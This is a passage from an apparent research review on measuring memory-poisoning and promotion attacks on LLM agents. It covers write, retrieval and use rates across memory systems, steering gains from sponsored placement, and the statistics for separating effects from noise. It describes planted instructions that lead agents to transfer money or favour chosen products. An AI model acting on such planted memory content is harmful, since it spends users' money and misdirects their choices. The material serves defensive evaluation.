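Acceptable options can still differ in ways that matter to the user. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) uses mock marketplaces in which one product best meets each request and others meet only its minimum requirements. It compares neutral marketplaces with versions that promote randomly chosen products other than the best one, through sponsored placement, late price disclosure and similar methods. On the hardest tasks, with 2,112 products each, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product in 90% of neutral trials and in none of the 50 trials with promotion. All 50 purchases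 in the trials with promotion met the minimum requirements, so a check of those requirements alone would have recorded no failures.

In 20 other tasks with much smaller catalogues of about 70 products each, the researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top without changing its price or features. Before the move, the agent looked at the product in 45 of 60 trials and never bought it. Afterwards, it looked at the product in all 60 and bought it in 48, a steering gain of 80 percentage points. The agent had usually seen the product before the move, so most of this gain cannot be due to the agent newly discovering it.

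If the options have prices or quality scores, an experimenter can express the increase in selections of the planted option as the money or quality that users lose. Suppose that a planted preference moves 15% of 1,000 hotel bookings to an equally good hotel that charges $12 more per booking. Every guest gets an acceptable room, but together the users pay $1,800 extra. Even if the prices were the same, rival hotels would lose 150 bookings for reasons unrelated to what they offer. When the agent chooses between tools, a planted preference may send the user's data to a company that the user would not have chosen.

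A steering gain can be harmless, because memory is supposed to influence choices. If a user has asked for vegetarian restaurants, these should make up a larger share of the agent's recommendations. The gain measures only how much a stored preference changes the agent's choices, so the experimenter has to establish separately whether the preference came from the user.

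## At which step did the manipulation take effect or fail?

Two agents can resist a manipulation equally well even though it fails at different steps. Pulipaka and colleagues tried to plant false memories in agents through documents, then gave the agents a task in a new session. On tasks related to the planted memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did what the attacker wanted in 3 of 100 cases, the only 3 in which it had stored the memory. GPT-5.4 had the same score on unrelated tasks, but it had stored the memory in 79 cases and retrieved it in 11 before acting on it in 3.

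A low final score can therefore mean that the agent never stored the content, never retrieved it, or read it and ignored it. The remaining risk differs in each case. Claude would be at risk from an attacker who found another way into its memory. GPT-5.4 would be at risk if the user asked for something closer to the planted memory. On related tasks, it did what the attacker wanted in 63 of 100 cases.

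### Write, retrieval and use rates

Three rates tell these explanations apart:

- The write rate is the share of attempts in which the agent stores the planted content.
- The retrieval rate is the share of those stored cases in which the agent later reads the content back.
- The use rate is the share of those retrieved cases in which the content changes what the agent does.

Their product is the end-to-end success rate. For GPT-5.4 on unrelated tasks:

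79/100 × 11/79 × 3/11 = 3/100

The middle numbers cancel because each rate is calculated only over the cases that passed the previous step. If all three rates were shares of the original 100 cases, their product would be 79% × 11% × 3% = 0.26%, less than a tenth of the true rate.

Published rates often have other denominators, and papers use similar names for different things:

| Source | Name of the rate | Event | Denominator |
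|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Retrieval success rate | The saved instruction influenced a later response | Attempts in which the agent saved it |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Retrieval rate | The agent retrieved the planted memory | Stored memories |
| Yang and colleagues | Retrieval success rate | The agent retrieved planted content | All later tasks, whether or not it had stored the content |
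| *MemSecBench* | Memory exploitation success rate | The agent recalled the content, adopted it and caused the harm defined in advance | Cases in which the content was in memory |

*MemSecBench* ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The harmful content reached memory in 84.2% of cases, and 59.6% of those cases ended in the defined harm. Both steps succeeded in 50.3% of all cases.

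The step rates that Zang and colleagues report for one attack cannot be multiplied together, because their retrieval rate also counts memories that had lost the harmful content during saving. In their tests, 76.1% of cases passed the write step, 94.2% passed the retrieval step and 73.4% ended as the attacker wanted. Multiplying the first two rates gives 71.7%, so a final rate of 73.4% would seem impossible even if the agent obeyed every retrieved memory.

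The steps also affect one another. In a separate comparison of four earlier attacks, Zang and colleagues found that agents retrieved the planted text in 93.1% of cases when it was inserted into memory unaltered, but in 77.9% after the memory software had processed it. Researchers therefore should not multiply a retrieval rate measured after direct insertion by a write rate measured in normal use.

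### Deciding whether a step succeeded

Memory software often rewrites what it saves, so evaluators must decide how much of the planted content has to survive to count as saved. Yang and colleagues count an exact copy, a reworded version that keeps the meaning, and a fragment that keeps part of it, though a fragment may be harmless. Rewording can also make the content more harmful. In an example from *MemSecBench*, a document contains a payment instruction that is valid only until 30 June, and the agent saves the instruction without the date. It therefore still follows the instruction in July and sends a payment to an obsolete account.

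The write rate also depends on which program does the saving. In some assistants, a separate model reads the conversation afterwards and saves the memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed the same conversations to five such models, Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the planted memory in 24.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8%.

When an agent stores nothing, its reply may indicate why. In the tests on agents' actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly refused the planted request in 61.2% of the cases in which it stored nothing. GPT-5.4 openly refused in only 3.0% of its such cases, and in most of the rest it carried on with the user's task. An open refusal is better evidence of a defence, since an agent that carried on with the task may not have recognised the planted text as an attack.

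The use rate needs a comparison, because an agent may read a planted note and then do what it would have done anyway. One way to make the comparison is to repeat the task with only the planted record removed. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an audit that combines this check with logs of what the memory system admitted and what the agent retrieved. The audit keeps every valid manipulated run in the denominator, including runs where a filter blocked the planted record. Medical researchers similarly count every patient assigned to a drug, even those who never took it.

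In the 200-question example, the use rate is 24/60, or 40%, but some of those 24 changes might have happened without the note. Repeating the 60 questions with the note removed would show roughly how many.

### Following one planted text through later tasks

*MemoryDojo* is the most detailed study of these steps across different memory systems. Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks from four fields: office work, travel, banking and messaging. In 93 sequences, all tasks come from one field. Another 31 mix the four fields, and the last 31 repeat the mixed sequences after a long history of harmless conversations. Each task is a new session with an empty context, so only the memory and the state of the user's accounts and files carry over.

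In the main tests, the planted text appears once, at the end of a tool result during the first task. It is meant to make the agent take a certain action, which depends on the field, such as transferring $10 to a certain account or recommending a certain hotel. A language model judges whether planted content is in memory after the first session, and whether the agent has retrieved any of it for each later task. The final measures leave out the first task, where the agent could act on the text without using its memory.

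These are the results for GPT-5.6-Luna on the 93 sequences from a single field:

| Memory system | Sequences with content stored | Later tasks with content retrieved | Use given retrieval | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 98.92% | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% | 45.70% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% | 38.71% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% | 16.67% |
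| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% | 14.52% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% | 24.73% |

For A-Mem, which saves each session as a note and links related notes, multiplying 89.84% by 23.39% gives the 21.02% of later tasks affected, with a rounding difference of 0.01 points. The same multiplication works in every row. The agent therefore hardly ever carried out the attacker's aim without having retrieved planted content, so coincidence can explain very little of the effect.

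The retrieval column already covers all later tasks, including those in sequences where the agent stored nothing. Multiplying this product by Mem0's write rate would therefore count the failed writes twice and give 4.8% instead of 7.90%.

Dividing the retrieval column by the write column gives a retrieval rate for stored content of about 93% for Mem0, 91% for A-Mem and 34% for Graphiti. These rates are rough because the sequences differ in length. Mem0 and Graphiti end up with almost the same share of affected tasks, but for different reasons. Mem0 saves short facts extracted from a session, which often leaves out the planted text, and the agent also follows the text less often after retrieving it. Graphiti nearly always stores the text but usually doesn't return it. It keeps a record of the whole session, but its search returns only short facts about how people and things are related. In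 one banking run, the stored record contained the exact text, but the facts returned by the search omitted it.

### Many tasks in a few sequences, or a few tasks in many

The manipulation affected about twice as many later tasks with Letta as with Graphiti (15.30% against 7.76%), but it affected more sequences at least once with Graphiti (24.73% against 16.67%).

The 93 sequences contain 802 tasks, of which 709 come after the first, or 7.6 per sequence. The number of affected tasks in an affected sequence is therefore:

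share of tasks affected × 7.6 / share of sequences affected

This gives about 7.0 tasks for Letta and 2.4 for Graphiti. When the planted text took effect in Letta, it affected task after task. Letta has a small core memory that the agent sees in every session, whatever the request, so a planted instruction stored there is always present. With Graphiti, the agent sees the text only when a search returns it.

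If the attacker wants one money transfer, the share of sequences is the relevant figure, because a single affected task is enough. The share of tasks better describes harm that builds up with repetition, as with biased recommendations. Both measures also depend on the length of the sequences. A longer sequence gives the attack more chances to succeed at least once. It also counts for more in the pooled share of tasks, since a sequence of 35 tasks contributes 34 later tasks and one of 3 tasks contributes 2.

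Using planted content can also lead to more retrieval later, because agents may save records of acting on it. With A-Mem, about 40% of the tasks in which the agent retrieved planted content involved at least one entry that had gained such content after the first session. Part of the retrieval rate therefore results from earlier use, so a system that stops the agent from acting on planted content may also lower later retrieval.

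### What the steps reveal about a stronger attack

Yang and colleagues then had another model revise the planted text for each of the five memory systems. The share of later tasks affected rose in all five, but the increase came from different steps. With Mem0, the write rate rose from 60.75% to 77.42%, and retrieval and use rose too. With A-Mem, storage and retrieval hardly changed, but the rate at which retrieved planted text was used doubled from 23.39% to 47.13%. With Letta, that rate rose from 23.59% to 64.06%, and the share of affected tasks reached 46.26%, the highest of the five.

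With Mem0, the revised text achieved the attacker's aim less often in the session where the agent first read it (9.68%, down from 20.97%) but more often in later tasks (21.02%, up from 7.90%). A test limited to the first session would have missed the increase in later tasks.

The revised text's effect also varied widely between models. With GLM-5.3-Flash and Letta, the agent retrieved planted content before every later task but carried out the aim in only 15.09% of them. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it retrieved the content less often (72.21%) but carried out the aim more often (46.26%). In each test, one model both handled the tasks and processed the memories, so some of the difference may come from how the text was stored.

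### What long harmless histories changed

For the last 31 sequences, Yang and colleagues filled the memory with an average of 48 earlier conversations, about 500 messages, before the first task. Comparing these sequences with the same tasks without a history shows which step the extra material affected:

| Memory system | Retrieved: no history → history | Use given retrieval: no history → history | Later tasks affected: no history → history |
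|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 69.99% → 37.98% | 11.78% → 12.27% | 8.24% → 4.66% |
| Memora | 74.42% → 44.18% | 11.34% → 12.03% | 8.44% → 5.32% |
| Letta | 55.66% → 7.94% | 25.67% → 0% | 14.29% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.02% → 19.38% | 16.92% → 13.32% | 6.43% → 2.58% |
| Graphiti | 13.17% → 5.32% | 20.76% → 28.99% | 2.73% → 1.54% |

With hundreds of other messages in the history, the agents stored the planted text about as often as before, but retrieved it far less often in every case because it had to compete with those messages. With A-Mem and Memora, agents that retrieved the text followed it just as often as before. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' coding experiment, by contrast, harmless filler made the agent more likely to follow a dangerous note.

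Starting with a history changed Letta's results the most. Letta had the highest share of affected tasks in the mixed sequences when it started without a history, but none when it started with one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory and how it summarised new material. A ranking of memory systems that were tested with empty memories could therefore be wrong for systems in regular use.

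An attack that reaches a small share of tasks can still affect many users. With Memora, the attack reached only 5.32% of later tasks after a long history, but succeeded at least once in 45.16% of sequences.

### Related and unrelated requests

A planted memory about software downloads may have no effect until the user asks the agent to install something. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this with 400 planted memories, 200 meant to change how the assistant converses and 200 meant to change how an agent acts. In each group, half of the later requests were related to the planted memory and half were not.

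A separate model read all the stored memories and picked out those relevant to the request. For the memories about actions, it picked the planted one for 94–98% of related requests and 13–18% of unrelated ones. For the memories about conversation, the figures were 90–95% and 3–8%. When given the planted memory, agents also acted on it less often in unrelated tasks (6–17%) than in related ones (60–89%).

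These rates come from tests with directly inserted memories. Pulipaka and colleagues also calculated end-to-end rates, in which a failed write counts as a failed attack. These are the results for agents' actions:

| Model | Write, related | Retrieval, related | Use, related | End to end, related | End to end, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65% | 2% |
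| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 100% | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66% | 3% |

Claude's two values of 100% are based on three cases. The 60% measured after direct insertion is a much better estimate of Claude's use rate. Conditional rates are unreliable when few cases pass the earlier steps, so reports should always give the counts alongside them.

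In the conversation tests, end-to-end attack success rates ranged from 41% for GPT-5.4 to 73.9% for related requests, and were at most 1% for unrelated ones. GPT-5.4 stored the memory in 94% of cases and the selecting model picked 95.7% of those, but GPT-5.4 used only 45.6% of the memories it received. Its relative resistance in conversation therefore came at the last step, using the memory, while Claude's resistance in the action tests came at the first step, storing it.

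How well the retrieval step protects an agent depends on the search method. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a common method that always returns the stored entries closest in meaning to the request, however distant they are. From a pool of 40 to 60 memories, it returned the planted action memory for 98–99% of unrelated requests, even when limited to five entries.

The researchers estimate that this search method would raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's end-to-end rate on unrelated tasks from 5% to 27.5%. They multiply a write rate of 66%, a retrieval rate of 100% and a use rate of 41.7%. But the use rate comes from only 12 cases, 5 of which led Gemini to use the planted memory. A selecting model had judged all 12 relevant, so Gemini was probably more likely to act on them than on the rest. When the researchers showed Gemini all its memories, it used the planted one in only 10.6% of the unrelated tasks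 where it had stored one, which gives an end-to-end rate of 7%. The true rate for this search method is probably closer to 7% than to 27.5%.

In *MemoryDojo*'s mixed sequences, agents often retrieved planted text for unrelated tasks but mostly ignored it. With A-Mem, the agent retrieved planted content in 81.97% of later tasks from the attack's own field and 66.00% of tasks from other fields. When it did retrieve planted content, it used it in 27.26% of same-field cases and 5.37% of other-field cases, a much larger drop. Most of the protection in that test came from the model's own judgement, whereas in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues with a selecting model, much of it came before the agent had read anything.

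### Right answers from bad memory

An answer can be right even though the memory behind it is wrong. *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter score for such cases, evidence-conditioned accuracy (ECA). An answer scores 1 if it is correct and the records selected for it include all the evidence it needs, up to date and free of attacks. Otherwise it scores 0. Because ECA requires all the needed evidence, it also covers cases that a use rate can miss, where planted records push useful ones out of the limited space for retrieved memories.

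In their main tests, a small model, Qwen3-4B, selected what to store in memory and which records to pass on, up to eight per question. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, then answered from those records. One test set had 866 rows (scored questions), based mostly on ordinary conversations. Another had 47 attacked rows, each a general-knowledge question for which the researchers had placed five false passages among genuine search results.

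With A-Mem managing the memory, the system answered 31 of the 47 attacked questions correctly (66.0%). Its evidence-conditioned accuracy was 0.0, because the selected records included a planted one every time. The larger model evidently produced many correct answers despite the false passages, perhaps because it could already answer the questions without them or because it gave more weight to the genuine passages. Anyone looking only at accuracy would have wrongly attributed this robustness to A-Mem.

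Zhao and colleagues measure attack success on the selected records because success rates based on answers barely distinguished one memory manager from another when the same model wrote all the answers. Those rates also counted some cases in which the attacker's answer appeared although no planted record had been selected. Measuring success on the selected records is why A-Mem can have an attack success rate of 100% and an accuracy of 66.0%.

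The score also exposed the cost of a defence. A-MemGuard drops retrieved records that seem unsafe or inconsistent with the others:

| Memory manager | ECA, attacked questions | ECA, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without extra training | 5.0% | 40.6% |
| Mem0 | 2.1% | 42.4% |
| A-Mem | 0.0% | 50.3% |
| A-MemGuard | 21.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B retrained for the task | 34.0% | 57.3% |

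A-MemGuard scored 16.3 points higher than the untrained manager on attacked questions but 7.3 points lower on ordinary ones, because it also dropped valid records. If both kinds of question count equally, the gain outweighs the loss only when more than about 31% of questions are under attack, since 0.31 × 16.3 roughly equals 0.69 × 7.3. An operator who considers one poisoned answer much worse than several ordinary mistakes would accept the defence at a lower attack rate.

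The gain is also less certain than the loss. There were only 47 attacked rows, so A-MemGuard's 21.3% represents 10 answers and Mem0's 2.1% represents one. On 50 questions built from the AgentPoison attack, A-MemGuard lowered evidence-conditioned accuracy from 64.0% to 44.0%.

Evidence-conditioned accuracy requires someone to label which records each question needs. A score of 0 may also mean only that one supporting record was missing, which is a much smaller problem than selecting a planted one. The reason for a low score is easier to find when ordinary accuracy and the share of questions for which a planted record was selected are reported too.

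### Is a right answer despite poisoned memory robust?

If robustness means that tampering does not change behaviour, A-Mem's 31 correct answers can count in its favour, provided it also answered those questions correctly in the clean run. A model that reads a false note but still answers correctly also deserves some credit, because an attacker may eventually get something past the earlier steps.

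Pulipaka and colleagues point out that when an agent ignores a planted entry without comment, the entry stays in memory and may suit the next request better. In the action tests, GPT-5.4 did not act on the planted memory in 103 of 200 tasks, but openly refused in only 6 of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not act on it in 134 tasks and openly refused in 49. A user whose agent silently ignores the entry has no reason to look for it. Removing it is also difficult. In *MemSecBench*, agents asked to repair their poisoned memories removed the harmful content and kept all the required harmless memories in only 56.1% of cases.

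The protection may also disappear when the question or the model changes. A model can use facts from its training to reject a false note about the capital of Australia, but its training doesn't include a customer's bank details. The results for Letta show that one model may follow planted text far more often than another, even though the other retrieves it every time.

It is sensible to count a correct answer as robust for that question and model, and to report how often the agent had planted content in its context when it answered correctly. For A-Mem, a fair description is that the agent answered 66% of attacked questions correctly, with planted content in its context every time. Claiming that the memory itself is safe requires showing a low write rate or a low retrieval rate, measured on requests related to the planted content.

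## How many answers must change before the effect is more than noise?

An agent that answers the same questions twice with the same memory usually answers some of them differently. This variation is repeat-run noise, and a manipulation has no demonstrated effect unless it changes more answers than a repeat run does.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this noise in coding agents. They ran 12 combinations of three models, two software frameworks and two randomness settings ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The share of solved tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a combination's best and worst runs. If the best run had been the clean run and the worst the manipulated run, accuracy would have appeared to drop by up to 6 points without any attack.

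Half of the combinations used temperature 0, at which a model should always pick the most probable next token, but their scores varied at least as much as at the usual settings. Rounding in the hardware and the way a server groups requests can change one token, and every later token depends on it. In one task, two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and the other a whole folder, and only the run that searched the folder fixed the bug. Lowering the temperature can also change the agent under test. With one framework, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual setting and 20.4% at temperature 0.

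Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, also found that noise persisted at temperature 0. They ran each reasoning method 30 times, and on one set of questions the best method outscored the second-best method in only 77% of runs. But in some tests from *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a small model run locally repeated its decisions almost exactly. Because noise can vary this much, experimenters need to measure it in their own agent.

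### Stable totals, changing answers

In *MemCode*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a memory system with GPT-4o-mini six times at temperature 0 on 1,540 questions about long conversations. The number of correct answers ranged from 1,199 to 1,212, a difference of 13 questions, or 0.84 percentage points. Accuracy varied more on small groups of questions, ranging from 43.75% to 50% on the 96 open-ended ones.

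Individual answers can be much less stable than such totals. With the second framework, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of the programming tasks, and its total was usually close to that. Yet Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that in five attempts it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its result would vary between attempts on 37.4% of tasks.

If an agent has probability p of answering a question correctly in any run, the chance that it is right in one of two runs and wrong in the other is 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.9, this is 18%. A change from right to wrong is as likely as the reverse, so noise does not bias the accuracy drop. But noise always raises the answer-change rate, because changes in both directions count toward it.

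### Subtracting the noise floor

The noise floor is the share of answers that change between two clean runs. Suppose two clean runs of a 200-question test disagree on 20 questions, or 10%. Five answers go from right to wrong, five from wrong to right and ten from one wrong answer to another, so accuracy stays the same. If the manipulated run differs from the first clean run on 40 questions, or 20%, the change is about 10 percentage points above the noise floor.

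The manipulation affects a slightly larger share of questions than the excess over the noise rate, because noise alone would have changed some of those answers anyway. Suppose 20% of all answers change, the manipulation always changes the answers it affects, and noise changes 10% of the rest. The affected share s then satisfies 0.20 = s + 0.10 × (1 − s), so s is about 11%, while the excess is 10 percentage points.

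A noise floor estimated from only two runs is uncertain. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 221 of 4,116 results (5.37%) changed between two runs, and 73 of those changes were in coding. According to the paper, two runs are not enough to distinguish ordinary noise from a period when the service was working badly. More clean runs, spread over the same period as the manipulated run, give a better estimate.

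The noise floor must also use the same statistic as the effect. Morla and colleagues had models score profiles that were identical except for names, which suggested six combinations of race and gender. In an early draft, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the average difference between two repeated runs. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for substantial discrimination. But it would be about 2.25 times as large on average even if names had no effect, because the extremes of six random scores tend to be further apart than two random scores. Similarly, someone who tests six planted notes and reports the gap between the best and worst accuracy should compare it with the same gap across six clean runs.

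### Testing the accuracy drop

In the 200-question example, 26 right answers became wrong and 8 wrong answers became right, so accuracy fell by 9 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only these 34 questions. If the manipulation had no effect, each would be equally likely to change in either direction. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would then be about 0.003. This probability is called the p-value, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

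The test already accounts for randomness in the answers, so subtracting a noise floor from the accuracy drop is unnecessary. However, it does not account for problems that affect a whole run, such as a change to the model between runs.

An interval shows how large the drop could be. With RW losses and WR gains, the usual 95% interval is:

drop ± 1.96 × √[((RW + WR)/N − drop²)/N]

This gives a drop of 9 ± 5.6 points, or roughly 3.4 to 14.6. The manipulation very probably lowered accuracy, but the drop could be modest or severe.

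A common mistake is to treat the two runs as independent samples, as if each had used a different set of 200 questions. The interval then widens to about 0.6 to 17.4 points, and the p-value rises to about 0.04. With 22 losses and 8 gains, a drop of 7 points, the mistake would change the conclusion, because the paired test gives p = 0.016 but the interval for independent samples includes zero.

The number of net losses needed for significance depends on how many answers change between right and wrong. These are the smallest splits with p below 0.05 in McNemar's exact test:

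| Answers that change between right and wrong | Losses and gains needed | Drop on 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 and 0 | 3 points |
| 10 | 9 and 1 | 4 points |
| 20 | 15 and 5 | 5 points |
| 34 | 24 and 10 | 7 points |
| 60 | 39 and 21 | 9 points |

Five changed answers can never be enough to show that the effect is more than noise, even if all five change from right to wrong. A noisier agent needs a larger drop in accuracy, because its random changes make an uneven split between newly wrong and newly right answers harder to recognise.

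The same test works for the other measures. For steering gain, if the agent switched to the planted option on 24 questions and away from it on 2, p ≈ 0.00001. For the answer-change rate, the test compares the number of questions whose answers changed only in the manipulated run with the number whose answers changed only in the repeated clean run. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) uses McNemar's test this way to check whether reordering the options changes more answers than repetition does. If 30 answers changed only under manipulation and 10 only on repetition, the change rate is 10 points higher under manipulation, with an interval of about 4 to 16 points.

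A p-value above 0.05 does not show that an agent is robust. Suppose that, out of 200 answers, five become wrong and five become right. The measured drop is zero, but the 95% interval runs from about −3.1 to 3.1 points, so a loss of 3 points remains possible. Anyone claiming robustness should decide beforehand how large a drop would be acceptable, then check that the whole interval lies below it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits in advance. It also runs its analysis on two samples from the same model, where there is no effect to detect. A memory test can include the same check by comparing two runs without memory manipulation.

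### Small tests and zero successes

Statisticians have used these methods for decades, but reports on language models often left them out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended reporting standard errors, comparing models question by question, and calculating beforehand how many questions are needed. Miller's confidence intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve.

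Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warned against relying on the central limit theorem with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with fewer questions. They recommend Wilson intervals, which suit proportions from small samples, or Bayesian intervals. The limits of 3.4 and 14.6 in the example are therefore approximate, but the exact test supports the same conclusion.

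The usual formula fails completely when an attack never succeeds. It gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if success were impossible. If the true success rate is r, the probability of seeing no successes in N independent trials is (1 − r)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit for r of about 3/N:

| Trials without a success | Success rate could still be up to about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 50 | 6% |
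| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The trials must be independent. In *MemoryDojo*, the attack affected 0% of Letta's tasks after a long harmless history, but those tasks came from only 31 sequences, each with one planted text. N is therefore closer to 31 than to the number of tasks, and the attack could still succeed in up to about 10% of such sequences.

### Repeated answers and shared memories

Asking each of 200 questions five times in each arm gives 1,000 answers per arm, but they cover only 200 questions. Treating all the answers as independent makes the interval too narrow. The simplest fix is to average the five scores for each question in each arm and compare the 200 averages between arms.

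Another remedy is the bootstrap. A program draws 200 questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers to each question together. It calculates the accuracy drop for that draw and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these drops form the 95% confidence interval.

Asking each question several times reduces the noise in its score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this noise from the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. On a 164-question programming test, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for a significant result in an unpaired analysis, and by about 8 points in a paired one, which compares the models question by question. Also averaging many answers per question reduced this to 2–4 points. Repeats cannot remove the uncertainty about how the agent would do on other questions.

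Questions that share a planted memory also belong together. If one false note about Australian cities misleads the agent on 20 questions, those 20 errors are not independent evidence that false notes work. The design effect estimates how much information is lost:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of questions per note, and ICC (the intraclass correlation) measures how similar the changes are among questions that share a note, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the 200 questions depend on ten notes, with 20 questions each, and the ICC is 0.2. The design effect is then 4.8, so the 200 questions give about as much information as 42 independent ones. The interval for the 9-point drop widens to roughly −3 to 21 points, which now includes zero.

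Even a small intraclass correlation (ICC) matters when questions come in large groups. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined a quiz with about 859 questions per subject. One pair of models scored 6.61 points apart, with an ICC of 0.036. Detecting a difference of that size would take 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 after accounting for the correlation within subjects.

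Standard errors adjusted for groups become unreliable when there are few groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that they still gave confidence intervals that were too narrow in small tests, and recommend Bayesian models that represent the groups directly. If all 200 questions depend on a single note, no correction can show how the agent would respond to a different note. Ten notes with 20 questions each are usually more informative than one note with 200.

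### Many models and topics

A test of five models on eight topics has 40 model-topic combinations, or cells. If the manipulation had no effect anywhere and each cell's test had a 5% false-positive rate, two cells would still look significant on average. If the cells were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so 40 tests lower it from 0.05 to 0.00125. The 26-to-8 split, with p ≈ 0.003, would no longer be significant if it came from one of 40 cells. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects, because it relaxes the threshold after each significant result. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, which suits a search for topics to investigate further.

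In *MemCode*, Li and colleagues compared two ways of searching memory on 1,540 questions. Only the first was right on 105 questions and only the second on 84, which gives p ≈ 0.15. Among the four question types, the clearest difference was on questions about time, where the split was 35 to 15 (p ≈ 0.007). Multiplying this p-value by four to correct for testing four types gives about 0.03, which is still significant. The split of 33 to 21 on questions that combine several facts was not significant even before correction (p ≈ 0.13).

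Researchers should choose the set of tests before seeing the results. Morla and colleagues changed theirs afterwards, because the original plan counted overlapping data twice. Four results remained significant after correction, whereas six would have under the original plan. They reported both figures, which lets readers judge the change. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes paired tests, grouped standard errors and corrections for multiple comparisons.

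### How many questions does a 3-point drop need?

The required number depends on the drop δ and on c, the share of questions that change between right and wrong in either direction:

N = 7.85 × (c − δ²)/δ²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 0.05 threshold. For a drop of 3 points (δ = 0.03):

| Share of questions that change between right and wrong | Questions needed |
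|---|---|
| 5% | About 430 |
| 10% | About 865 |
| 17%, as in the 200-question example | About 1,475 |

Running the agent twice without manipulation on a small set of questions gives a rough minimum for c, because run-to-run noise will also be present under manipulation. If c is 17%, a test with 200 questions can reliably detect only accuracy drops of about 8 percentage points or more.

Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% would require about 2,940 questions per run if the runs were treated as independent. Across 40 comparisons of models, Kotawala found that the paired calculation typically needed less than half as many questions as the unpaired one. Some common calculators report the size of one of two independent groups, and users who then adjust that number for pairing end up with about half the questions they need. In one of Kotawala's examples, they would get 515 instead of 1,028.

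In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, assuming no random variation between repeated answers to the same question. With the amount of variation Miller assumes elsewhere in the paper, and one answer per question, the same formula gives about 3,900. Collecting several answers per question reduces this number, but if questions share memories, it must be multiplied by the design effect.

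An experimenter who cares only about a fixed set of tasks can add runs instead of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues' formula gives four runs per arm to detect a 3-point drop, assuming the typical variation they found on their 500 tasks. Those runs can establish a drop on those tasks, but a claim about other tasks must also account for how results vary with the tasks chosen.

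## What did a quiz experiment with these measures find?

In June 2026, Sakib and Das published *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, which applies an answer-change rate and a steering gain to ordinary multiple-choice questions. The experiment is small, and the paper gives enough figures to check its main claims by hand.

### The agent and the three manipulations

Sakib and Das ran their quiz agent on GPT-5.4 mini, a 2026 model, and on three models from 2024: GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemma2-9B and Microsoft's Phi3-14B. The questions covered cybersecurity, machine learning and computer networking. With clean memory, accuracy on one set of cybersecurity questions ranged from about 60% for Phi3-14B to about 98% for GPT-5.4 mini.

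In one test, Sakib and Das put false facts into the agent's memory, asked clean questions and counted how many answers differed from the clean run. They call the result an attack success rate, but it is an answer-change rate because it counts changes in either direction.

The other two tests promoted option C. In one, the agent saw five examples whose answer was always C. In the other, it received feedback favouring C after its first answer and could retry at most once. Sakib and Das then calculated the steering gain for C.

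The design has two strengths. All four models ran in the same agent and answered the same clean questions, and the paper reports the clean-run share of C beside each later share. Many papers on memory attacks leave out such a baseline.

### The false-fact results as counts

Sakib and Das report that 7.80% of answers changed after they planted false facts. Their table gives percentages for each model and topic. Every percentage fits a whole number of answers out of 58 questions on cybersecurity, 110 on machine learning and 98 on networking. For example, 1.72% is one answer in 58. These add up to 266 questions per model, or 1,064 for four models, which matches the total in the paper.

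The counts, totals and p-values from here on are recalculations from the published percentages, not figures from the paper.

| Model | Cybersecurity (58) | Machine learning (110) | Networking (98) | All topics (266) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 (0%) | 1 (0.91%) | 0 (0%) | 1 (0.4%) |
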